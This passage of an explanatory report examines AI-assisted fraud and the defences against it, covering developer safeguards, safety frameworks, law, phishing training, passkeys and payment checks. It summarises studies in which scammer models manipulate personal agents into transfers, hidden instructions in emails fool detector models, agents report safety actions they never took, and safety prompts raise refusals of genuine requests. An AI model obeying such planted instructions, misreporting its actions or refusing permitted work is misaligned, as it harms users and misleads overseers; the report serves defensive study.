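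They don't report how many people have applied, how many Anthropic turned down or whether any approved user later misused the access, so the main reason to think the programme helps is that the idea is sensible. According to Anthropic's September report, an attacker who had broken into companies and extorted them claimed to have also collected legitimate bug bounties, which firms pay to outsiders who report security flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the same companies. If the claim is true, this criminal had the kind of professional record that a verification programme might accept.

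Verification means paperwork and delay for honest users. It is easiest for employees of established security firms and hardest for students, freelancers and people in countries where documents are difficult to check.

Restricting an ability to verified users also works only if few people need it. A developer can ask a few thousand penetration testers for proof of employment, but it can't ask everybody who wants help with a message to a date. Requiring identity documents from all users would make bans more effective because replacement accounts would be more expensive, but it would end anonymous use for hundreds of millions of people. Criminals could still open accounts in other people's names, as happened to the victims of the job scams Wannenmacher describes.

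### Passing findings on

OpenAI observes that attackers may spread an operation over several platforms and AI models, so each company may see only some of the clues. If three companies each saw five of the fifteen clues in the earlier example, each would put the chance of fraud at about 0.3% and would have no grounds to act. If they pooled their clues, they would put the chance at 77%.

Anthropic shares technical traces and descriptions of attackers' methods with other companies and with governments. WhatsApp's tip about the scam network in Poipet shows that sharing can reveal operations a single company missed. This one case can't show how often that happens, since tips that reveal nothing rarely appear in reports.

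When companies share information about suspected misuse, they can harm users who may never find out. Information about users can reach companies they didn't choose, and one company's mistaken suspicion can spread to several others. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing traces of an operation, such as the addresses of fake websites, rather than conversations or names.

### Resellers, stolen keys and open-weight models

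All of these safeguards except refusal training depend on the developer knowing something about who is using its model, and the developer can lose that knowledge in several ways.

Resellers buy access to a model and sell it to their own customers. Many are legitimate businesses, but the developer sees the reseller's account and may know nothing about the customer using it, who may be someone like the dating-app studio. Developers can require resellers to check their customers and can cut off resellers that don't, but those resellers' honest customers then lose service too.

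When a thief uses a stolen access key, the requests appear to come from a real customer with a good record. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic found that attackers took a victim's AI keys and used one of them for about three weeks against other organisations, including a French retail chain. Banning the account would have affected the victim too. Developers can look for sudden changes in how a customer uses the model, and customers can set spending limits and replace their keys regularly.

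Developers of open-weight models have none of these controls, and users can retrain the models, which may undo their refusals. The developer's last real decision is whether to publish the weights, because it can't withdraw them afterwards.

How much this matters depends on the crime. The best open-weight models lag some months behind the best closed ones, so an attacker who needs the strongest model to break into a well-defended network still has to get past a company's filters. Scammers can use weaker models, as the results with small open-weight models in Braunschweig and in the political persuasion experiment suggest. Leading companies' safeguards are therefore likely to be much more effective against difficult intrusions than against scams that rely on friendly conversation.

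### Persuasion in the companies' safety frameworks

Large developers publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model and what they will do if the model has them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in opposite directions on persuasion.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI also promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion from the list. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

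Fraud meets only some of the criteria on this list. It is plausible, and experiments with tens of thousands of people have shown that persuasion can be measured. The harm can also be irremediable, because victims often can't recover their money. But fraud fails on novelty, because people committed it long before AI, and on severity. The framework defines "severe" harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Losses from all online crime reported to the FBI in 2025 came to about $21 billion.

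OpenAI's decision thus follows from its criteria, at least for fraud, and the dispute is about whether those criteria are right. According to Fortune, some specialists praised the update's clearer risk categories, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns about the update. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had removed persuasion even from the list of risks it was still researching. Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but thinks this doesn't excuse the developer. He points to the old framework's "Critical" level, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Such a model would surely count as a severe risk.

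The old threshold was a poor fit for fraud, however. A scammer only has to convince the small share of people who respond, rather than almost anyone, so a model could be extremely useful for fraud while remaining far below "Critical". Restoring the category unchanged would have guarded more against political or military danger than against romance baiting.

Five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. A Critical Capability Level is the point at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the new level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". When Axios asked what Google was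 doing to limit the danger, a representative said it was tracking the ability and had developed new tests, measures that can detect a problem but not prevent it.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) gives the company's reasons. King argues that as models get better at natural conversation, developers have to examine how those models affect people. King distinguishes persuasion with facts, which helps people choose in their own interest, from manipulation, which exploits their weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. The distinction is clear in principle but harder to apply to fraud, because a scammer may be patient, kind and reasonable, and lie only about who they are and where the money goes.

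Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) keeps harmful manipulation as one of three kinds of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It limits the category to misuse that could reasonably lead to large-scale harm. It also introduced lower thresholds, which require precautions when a risk is significant but not yet severe. These thresholds would suit fraud well, but Google DeepMind created them only for those weapons and for models that might escape human control.

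*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the lower thresholds but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. The framework doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when Google's own teams disagree.

Google DeepMind's framework contains another reason to expect little from the manipulation threshold. When the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, because its own release would then add little danger. OpenAI likewise reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, though it promises to announce any change and to remain more protective than the competitor. This argument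 is sound for each company individually, but because open-weight models can already hold a persuasive conversation, every developer can use this argument to justify doing less about persuasion.

OpenAI has since brought the subject back in a limited way with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations. Harmful manipulation is one of the document's four risk categories, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no levels for this category. It argues that monitoring after release suits these risks better than testing beforehand. That argument is reasonable for fraud, because OpenAI found the dating apps and the Indonesian romance scam by monitoring accounts, and no laboratory test would have revealed them. But the approach means that no test result on manipulation would by itself lead OpenAI to hold back a model.

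The same document is far more concrete about cyberattacks, for which it defines three levels of ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI, Astra can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to add stronger safeguards.

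| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion before 2025 | Tracked, with risk levels | Not tracked |
| Change | Dropped in April 2025 | Added in September 2025 |
| Position in 2026 | "Exploratory" category in a separate legal document, no levels | One exploratory threshold, for large-scale harm |
| Main response | Monitoring after release | Tests with human participants before release |
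| Cyberattacks | Tracked, "Critical" level reached in September 2026 | Tracked, with its own threshold |

Both frameworks may change soon. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because Astra was approaching the critical level for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its framework since May 2024.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules matter most for the leading developers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which names four risks that a developer has to consider, including cyber offence and harmful manipulation. CIO Dive reports that developers also have to keep technical documentation for EU officials to review.

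California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

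| | EU code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework |
| Time to report a critical or serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Threshold in money | None | More than $1 billion from one incident | $1 billion |
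| Does ordinary fraud reach it? | Possibly, on a very large scale | Almost never | Almost never |

### Does ordinary fraud count?

California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk includes a model doing what would be theft if a human did it. It expressly mentions "theft by false pretense", the legal term for taking property through lies. However, two further conditions exclude nearly every known case.

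The model has to act without meaningful human oversight. In the frauds that Anthropic and OpenAI have described, people generally chose the targets, ran the business or asked for the money. Even in the espionage campaign of November 2025, where Claude did most of the tactical work, human operators approved the major steps.

The other condition is that a single incident contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage or lost property. The AI-related crimes reported to the FBI in 2025 caused $893 million in losses, so they would have fallen short even if they had all been one scheme. At the average reported loss of about $40,000, a fraud would need about 25,000 victims to reach $1 billion, and a court would have to accept that all those thefts were one incident.

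An attack on computers could meet the law's threshold more easily, because one piece of malicious software can damage thousands of companies in a day. Such an attack might well begin by deceiving an employee, but the law would apply because of what happened to the computers, and only if the model had acted largely by itself.

The European rules could cover more of this misuse. The code describes harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. Long conversations in which people don't realise what is influencing them are a particular concern. A network of personas that chats with tens of thousands of people fits that description well. But the risk must also be systemic, with a significant effect on the European market or on society, so a fraud against a few hundred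 pensioners wouldn't qualify.

Developers have some freedom to interpret what counts as harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance framework lists influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to sway public opinion or undermine democracy as examples, but doesn't mention fraud. The list isn't exhaustive, so OpenAI hasn't excluded fraud, but a regulator who wanted the company to assess romance baiting would have to argue that it counts.

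California's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks may also discourage precise promises. If a developer commits to a measurable limit on manipulation, the state can check whether it complies and possibly fine it if it doesn't, whereas calling its approach exploratory creates very little obligation. That is a good reason for lawmakers to specify some of the frameworks' content themselves.

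Current proposals mostly concern larger dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation built on risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of development. Audits could cover fraud, but only if the law required it. A modest duty could be useful, such as publishing how many accounts a developer closed for fraud, how long each had been active, and how many closures it reversed on appeal. These figures would show whether bans hinder scammers and how often developers wrongly ban honest users.

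## What protects the people who are targeted?

Some scams get past the developer's safeguards, and others face none because the scammer runs an open-weight model. The remaining defences come from the people who receive the messages and from their employers, banks and phone companies. Defences that still work when the person believes the message are generally stronger than those that depend on somebody noticing the deception.

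### Training staff to notice

Large organisations usually train staff through a yearly online security course and fake phishing emails. The security team sends these emails between courses and shows a page of advice to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied both methods among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare provider in California.

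The organisation randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950, and each employee received one test email a month for eight months in 2023. In four groups, people who clicked saw advice, which was either general or about the email they had just received. Some groups only had to read the advice, while others had to answer questions. People in the fifth group who clicked saw only an error message.

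The annual course had no detectable effect. Staff who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue. (Nobody randomised this comparison, but the date on which people joined largely decided when their course fell due.)

The advice pages helped slightly. Averaged over the ten emails, about 12% of people in the four trained groups clicked, which was 1.7 percentage points lower than in the group that saw the error message. That matters little to an attacker who needs only one click. If each of *n* recipients clicks with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them does is

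1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 20 recipients, this comes to about 92% for trained staff and 95% for untrained staff.

The subject of the email affected click rates far more than the training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of staff clicked at least once. If a model helps an attacker find a better pretext, the extra clicks could easily outnumber those the training prevents.

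More than half of the visits to an advice page ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of the sessions. People who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who had started one and left, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues think the interactive sessions helped, because people who finished the pages that only needed reading did no better than those who didn't. But the interactive pages took more effort, so finishing one may be a stronger sign that someone was already careful.

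The advice may not explain even the 1.7 points. The advice pages immediately told people that they had failed a test, whereas people who saw the error message may never have found out. Ho and colleagues cite a smaller experiment in which emails warning of consequences for failing future tests worked as well as training.

Employers might hope to focus on the people who keep clicking on phishing emails. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) covers 17 phishing test campaigns among 19,341 employees of a large research university between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not. Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click, together with the advice that followed it, raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They attribute most repeat clicking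 to lasting differences between people, such as technical knowledge or a high-pressure job. The lower estimate supports this, but the higher one would account for about two thirds of the 10.7-point gap between the two groups.

Everyone who clicked saw an advice page, so these data can't show whether advice is better than none, only how the pages compare. The tendency to click again largely disappeared after pages that dealt with emotions and mental shortcuts, or that urged staff to report suspicious emails. Pages that marked the warning signs in the email slightly increased that tendency.

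### Letting one alert person protect the rest

When an employee reports a suspicious email, the report can protect colleagues who noticed nothing. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues describe a 15-month study of about 14,000 company employees. Pooling the employees' reports was an effective way to detect phishing and made little extra work for the company. Giving employees advice after they clicked on a phishing email did not help and may have done harm.

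Few people need to report a message. Staff in the university data reported only 5.6% of the test emails. If 100 people receive the same message and each independently has a 5.6% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 99.7%.

The method is weaker when a model writes a separate message for each person. A report of one message doesn't immediately expose the others, and a given recipient has a 5.6% chance of reporting it. Security teams can still look for features the messages share, such as the sender or the linked website.

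### Software that looks for deception

A model can read every message without getting tired or busy. In a 2024 study that sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers, researchers also had models rate a larger set of emails, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. With only 18 legitimate emails, however, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%, which would be intolerable in an ordinary inbox. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports accuracy above 90% for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3, but also finds that attackers could manipulate such models, for example with instructions hidden in an email.

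Tests on old emails overstate how well models detect phishing. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) had six models act as inbox assistants. All six caught every phishing email taken from public collections, some of which go back about twenty years and may well have been in the models' training data. The researchers then used emails adapted to how such assistants behave. Among nine further assistants, four recognised fewer than 10% of these emails and complied with more than 45% of the requests in them. Some models did much better, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash from the original six.

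A scam conversation is harder to judge than an email because the evidence arrives bit by bit. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 300 invented conversations about renting a home, 240 of them scams. Each model saw the conversations in stages, and at every stage it could let the renter continue, advise a check, give a warning or stop the conversation. It also had to name what was wrong.

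| Model | Intervened in scams | Intervened and named the right problem | Intervened in honest conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24.2% | 11.7% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 44.6% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 34.2% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 81.3% | 1.7% |

Llama intervened in honest conversations at least as often as in scams, so its warnings were no sign that the renter was being scammed. Claude did far better, and nearly all its interventions came before the scammer asked for anything. Most of the other models are older or much smaller, so the table is weak evidence of what current models can do.

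The third column matters because a renter who gets the wrong warning may check the wrong thing. If the landlord is genuine but the payment link is fake, a renter warned about the landlord's identity will check it, find nothing wrong, and pay with more confidence than before. Even Claude intervened in 51 of the 60 scams in which the contact had no control over the property on offer, but named the right problem in only 16.

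Xu and colleagues used fixed messages, so the scammer could not respond to a warning by changing the story. They also had no human users, so they could not test whether people would believe a warning. Someone who has chatted with a persona every evening for six weeks may trust it more than software that flags it as a fraud.

### Sign-in that works for people who are fooled

People can type a password, or a one-time code sent by text message, into a fake website, which then passes them to the real one. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, argues in a text republished by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, that a scammer who can get someone's username and password can probably get the code too.

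A passkey removes the secret that a person could give away. When someone creates a passkey for a website, their device generates two linked keys, keeps the private one and gives the site the public one. At each sign-in, the site sends a new random number. The owner unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the number with the private key for that web address. The site checks the signature with the public key. A lookalike site has a different address, so the device has no key for it.

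NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define phishing resistance as protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant" (the person signing in). Under this definition, methods in which people type in a code don't count as phishing-resistant. CISA's *USDA Stops Credential Phishing with FIDO Authentication* describes how the US Department of Agriculture introduced phishing-resistant sign-in, which covers about 40,000 staff. According to CISA, attackers can't take over an account even if they trick an employee into doing what they ask. This protection follows from the design of the sign-in method, so it is a firmer basis for confidence than a click rate from a test.

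Passkeys are spreading quickly. Microsoft's *World Passkey Day* (2026) cites an estimate of 5 billion in use and reports that phishing-resistant sign-in covers 99.6% of the company's own users and devices. Passkeys were due to become the default for its business sign-in service in September, according to ITPro's *Passkeys will soon be the default authentication method in Microsoft Entra ID*. (Microsoft, which sells such services, also warns of AI phishing with click rates "as high as 54%". That matches the rate among 26 volunteers in the 2024 experiment.)

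The weak point is account recovery after someone loses their device. Attackers can pose as the owner and ask for new credentials, which means deceiving help desk staff instead of the owner. The National Law Review, summarising a 2025 warning from CISA and its partners about the criminal group Scattered Spider, notes that impersonating employees or IT staff still works well. Microsoft now offers account recovery through an identity document and a face check, and from January 2027 its business service will stop accepting security questions for password resets.

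Passkeys protect only the sign-in. NIST's *Phishing Resistance* cautions that phishing can also aim to install malicious software or collect personal information. Passkeys also don't help victims who sign in to their real bank and send the money themselves.

### A fake invoice meets the defences

In an invented example, a criminal takes over the email account of a building firm's timber supplier and finds a genuine invoice for £40,000. The criminal then emails the firm's accounts clerk from the supplier's real address, claiming that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number.

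The clerk has been trained to look for an odd address, clumsy language or a strange link, but the message has none of these. A model that reads the whole correspondence might notice that the bank details have changed and warn the clerk, who can still dismiss the warning. Xu and colleagues call this kind of deception transaction-path substitution, because everything is in order except where the money goes. Passkeys at the supplier would have made the takeover much harder, but they make no difference at the building firm, since nobody is trying to sign in there.

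The firm also requires the clerk to confirm every change of bank details by phone, using the number in the original contract. The clerk calls, and the supplier knows nothing about a new account. The check works because the criminal controls the mailbox but not the supplier's phone. The clerk doesn't need to be suspicious, because the rule covers legitimate changes too.

The check depends on the number the clerk dials. It fails if the clerk replies to the email or calls a number printed in it, since either leads back to the criminal. An incoming call from someone claiming to be the supplier is no better, even in a familiar voice, because software can clone voices. NIST bars voice comparison as a way of confirming identity at sign-in. The check also fails when a busy clerk skips it, so firms do better if their payment software blocks a new account until someone has recorded the call.

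Suppose the clerk does skip it. The firm requires a second person to approve payments over £10,000. If each person on their own would let a fake request through with probability *q*, and the second person relies on the first without checking in a share *s* of cases, the request gets through both with probability

*q* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*).

If each check misses 30% of fake requests (*q* = 30%) and the two checks are independent, 9% get through. If the second person simply trusts the clerk 80% of the time, about 26% get through, which is hardly better than the 30% with the clerk alone. A second approver is therefore most useful when they make the phone call themselves. Requiring two approvals also stops a caller posing as the director from getting the money by pressuring a single employee.

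Finally, the bank holds the first payment to any new account for 24 hours. The delay saves the money only if somebody discovers the fraud in that time. The supplier might notice the break-in the same afternoon and warn its customers. If it notices nothing until the invoice is overdue, the money will have been gone for weeks. Delays should work best against frauds that depend on urgency, such as one in which a fake police officer demands a fine within the hour. They are much weaker against romance baiting, because a victim who has trusted a persona for two months will probably still trust it a day later.

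Each of these procedures takes up honest people's time. Every new supplier waits an extra day for its first payment, and somebody has to make the calls. There is also much less field evidence for them than for training, and nothing comparable to the San Diego trial, so the case for them rests mainly on reasoning about how they work.

### When the target is a personal agent

Some people now let an agent read their messages and make payments for them, so a scammer may only need to deceive the agent. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated apps for payments, shopping, travel, work and other everyday tasks. A model played the scammer and could message the agent but not change the agent's instructions. An attack succeeded if the agent made an unauthorised transfer or leaked sensitive information.

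Across the 160 tasks in Chinese, attack success rates for the 11 models tested ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against the small model Qwen3-8B. Across the 160 tasks in English, the range for ten models was 38.8% to 94.4%. The same model could do much worse in one language than in the other. Attacks on GPT-5.4, for example, succeeded 18.1% of the time in Chinese and 43.1% in English.

In the Chinese tests, the agents checked only 14.5% of the scammer's claims on average, although they could often have contacted a relative or looked something up. The scams succeeded much more often in the harder tasks, where the agents had no way to check. He and colleagues conclude that access to a second channel is the main defence, but their design can't quite establish this because the scammer in the harder tasks also knew much more about the user. Checking alone was also not enough. DeepSeek-v4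 checked most often, at 31.6% of claims, and still fell for 75% of the attacks. In the hardest tasks, an accomplice answered the agent's enquiry and confirmed the story, as a criminal would when a victim calls the number on a fake invoice.

Telling an agent to be careful can help it resist attacks. With added safety instructions, GPT-5.4 fell for only 0.6% of the Chinese attacks, but in a separate test it refused 55% of genuine requests, up from 45% without the instructions. Even with these instructions, 45% of attacks succeeded when the scammer's messages included commands aimed at the agent. Some agents also reported safety measures they hadn't taken, such as calling the police, and another model, GLM-5, did this more often after it received safety instructions.

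An agent's owner can limit the damage without relying on the agent's judgment, for example by setting a low spending limit and personally approving every new payee. Keeping passwords out of the agent's reach also helps. Agents have repeatedly fetched real passwords from a password manager and entered them on a phishing page. A passkey would not have worked on that page, because a passkey works only on the site it was registered for.

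### Rules for callers, chatbots, banks and platforms

Few people can arrange for a second person to approve payments from their own savings, so lawmakers have placed some duties on the businesses whose services scammers use.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ruling on AI voices | Callers | Get consent before making robocalls with an AI voice | February 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Suppliers of AI systems that talk to people | Make sure people know they are dealing with a machine | 2 August 2026 |
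| UK reimbursement rules | Banks and other payment firms | Refund victims of transfer fraud, up to £85,000 | 7 October 2024 |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Banks, phone companies and digital platforms, once designated | Take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams | Parliament passed it in February 2025; duties start by sector |

The US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone companies, ruled that a voice generated by AI counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers who use one without consent break that law whether or not they steal anything, and the people they call can sue. The ruling followed calls to New Hampshire voters in January 2024 that imitated President Biden. The Commission later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million for disguising where they came from, and a phone company that carried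 them paid $1 million. Both penalties were based on rules about caller identification, so they don't show that the ruling on AI voices works. There seems to be no good measurement of the ruling's effect on fraudulent calls.

The European duty applies to chatbots as well as AI voices. A supplier must design the system to tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duty is only four months old, so it is too early to judge its effect.

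In Britain, when a fraudster tricks someone into sending a domestic bank transfer, the sending and receiving banks normally split the cost of a refund equally. Banks can refuse to refund customers who were grossly negligent, unless those customers were vulnerable, and can deduct up to £100 from a claim. In the first three months of these rules, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, victims got back 86% of the money in claims that the rules covered.

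A refund moves the loss from the victim to the banks, and the fraudster keeps the money. The refund rules reduce fraud only if the cost leads banks to stop more payments and close more of the accounts that fraudsters use to receive money. In late 2024, banks also gained the power to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual. By the industry's count, reported cases of this type of fraud fell by about a fifth in 2024, but the refund rules covered only the last three months of that year.

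Critics worry that people will take less care if they expect a refund. The San Diego trial suggests that the drop in care may be small, since even training did little to change how often people clicked. A bigger limitation is that the rules don't cover transfers abroad or payments in cryptocurrency. Most of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI involved cryptocurrency, so a similar rule in the United States would exclude much of the money lost.

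Australia's law spreads the duty more widely. It can require a social media company to act against scam advertisements, a phone company to block calls and a bank to stop payments, with fines of around A$50 million or more for serious breaches. Victims are not guaranteed a refund, but they can seek compensation from a company that failed in its duties. Reported scam losses in Australia fell by about a quarter in 2024, before Parliament passed the law, so the fall is not evidence that the law works.

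### Why make rules that fraudsters will ignore?

People who are willing to steal a pensioner's savings will also break a rule that requires chatbots to identify themselves. The dating-app studio that Anthropic exposed had instructed its personas never to disclose that they were automated. California has had a law since 2019 against using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something, but the studio was still selling to American users.

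Supporters of disclosure rules can reply that a breach of these rules is easier to prove than fraud. A prosecutor alleging fraud usually has to show what the operator intended. Under the European rule, it may be enough to show that a machine held the conversation and that nobody told the user. The rule also gives app stores, advertisers and payment companies a clear reason to drop a business before anyone has established how much its customers lost.

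This reply is convincing for businesses like the dating apps, which needed an app store and a way to charge users, but much less so for a romance scammer who works from a compound under a false name and can change accounts in an afternoon. Imposing duties on banks and phone companies is more promising against that scammer because it doesn't depend on the scammer's cooperation.

Disclosure rules could even help such scammers a little. If every legitimate chatbot identifies itself, people may come to assume that anyone who doesn't is human. Researchers could test this by having volunteers chat with several chatbots that identify themselves and then with one that doesn't, then asking if they thought the last one was a person.
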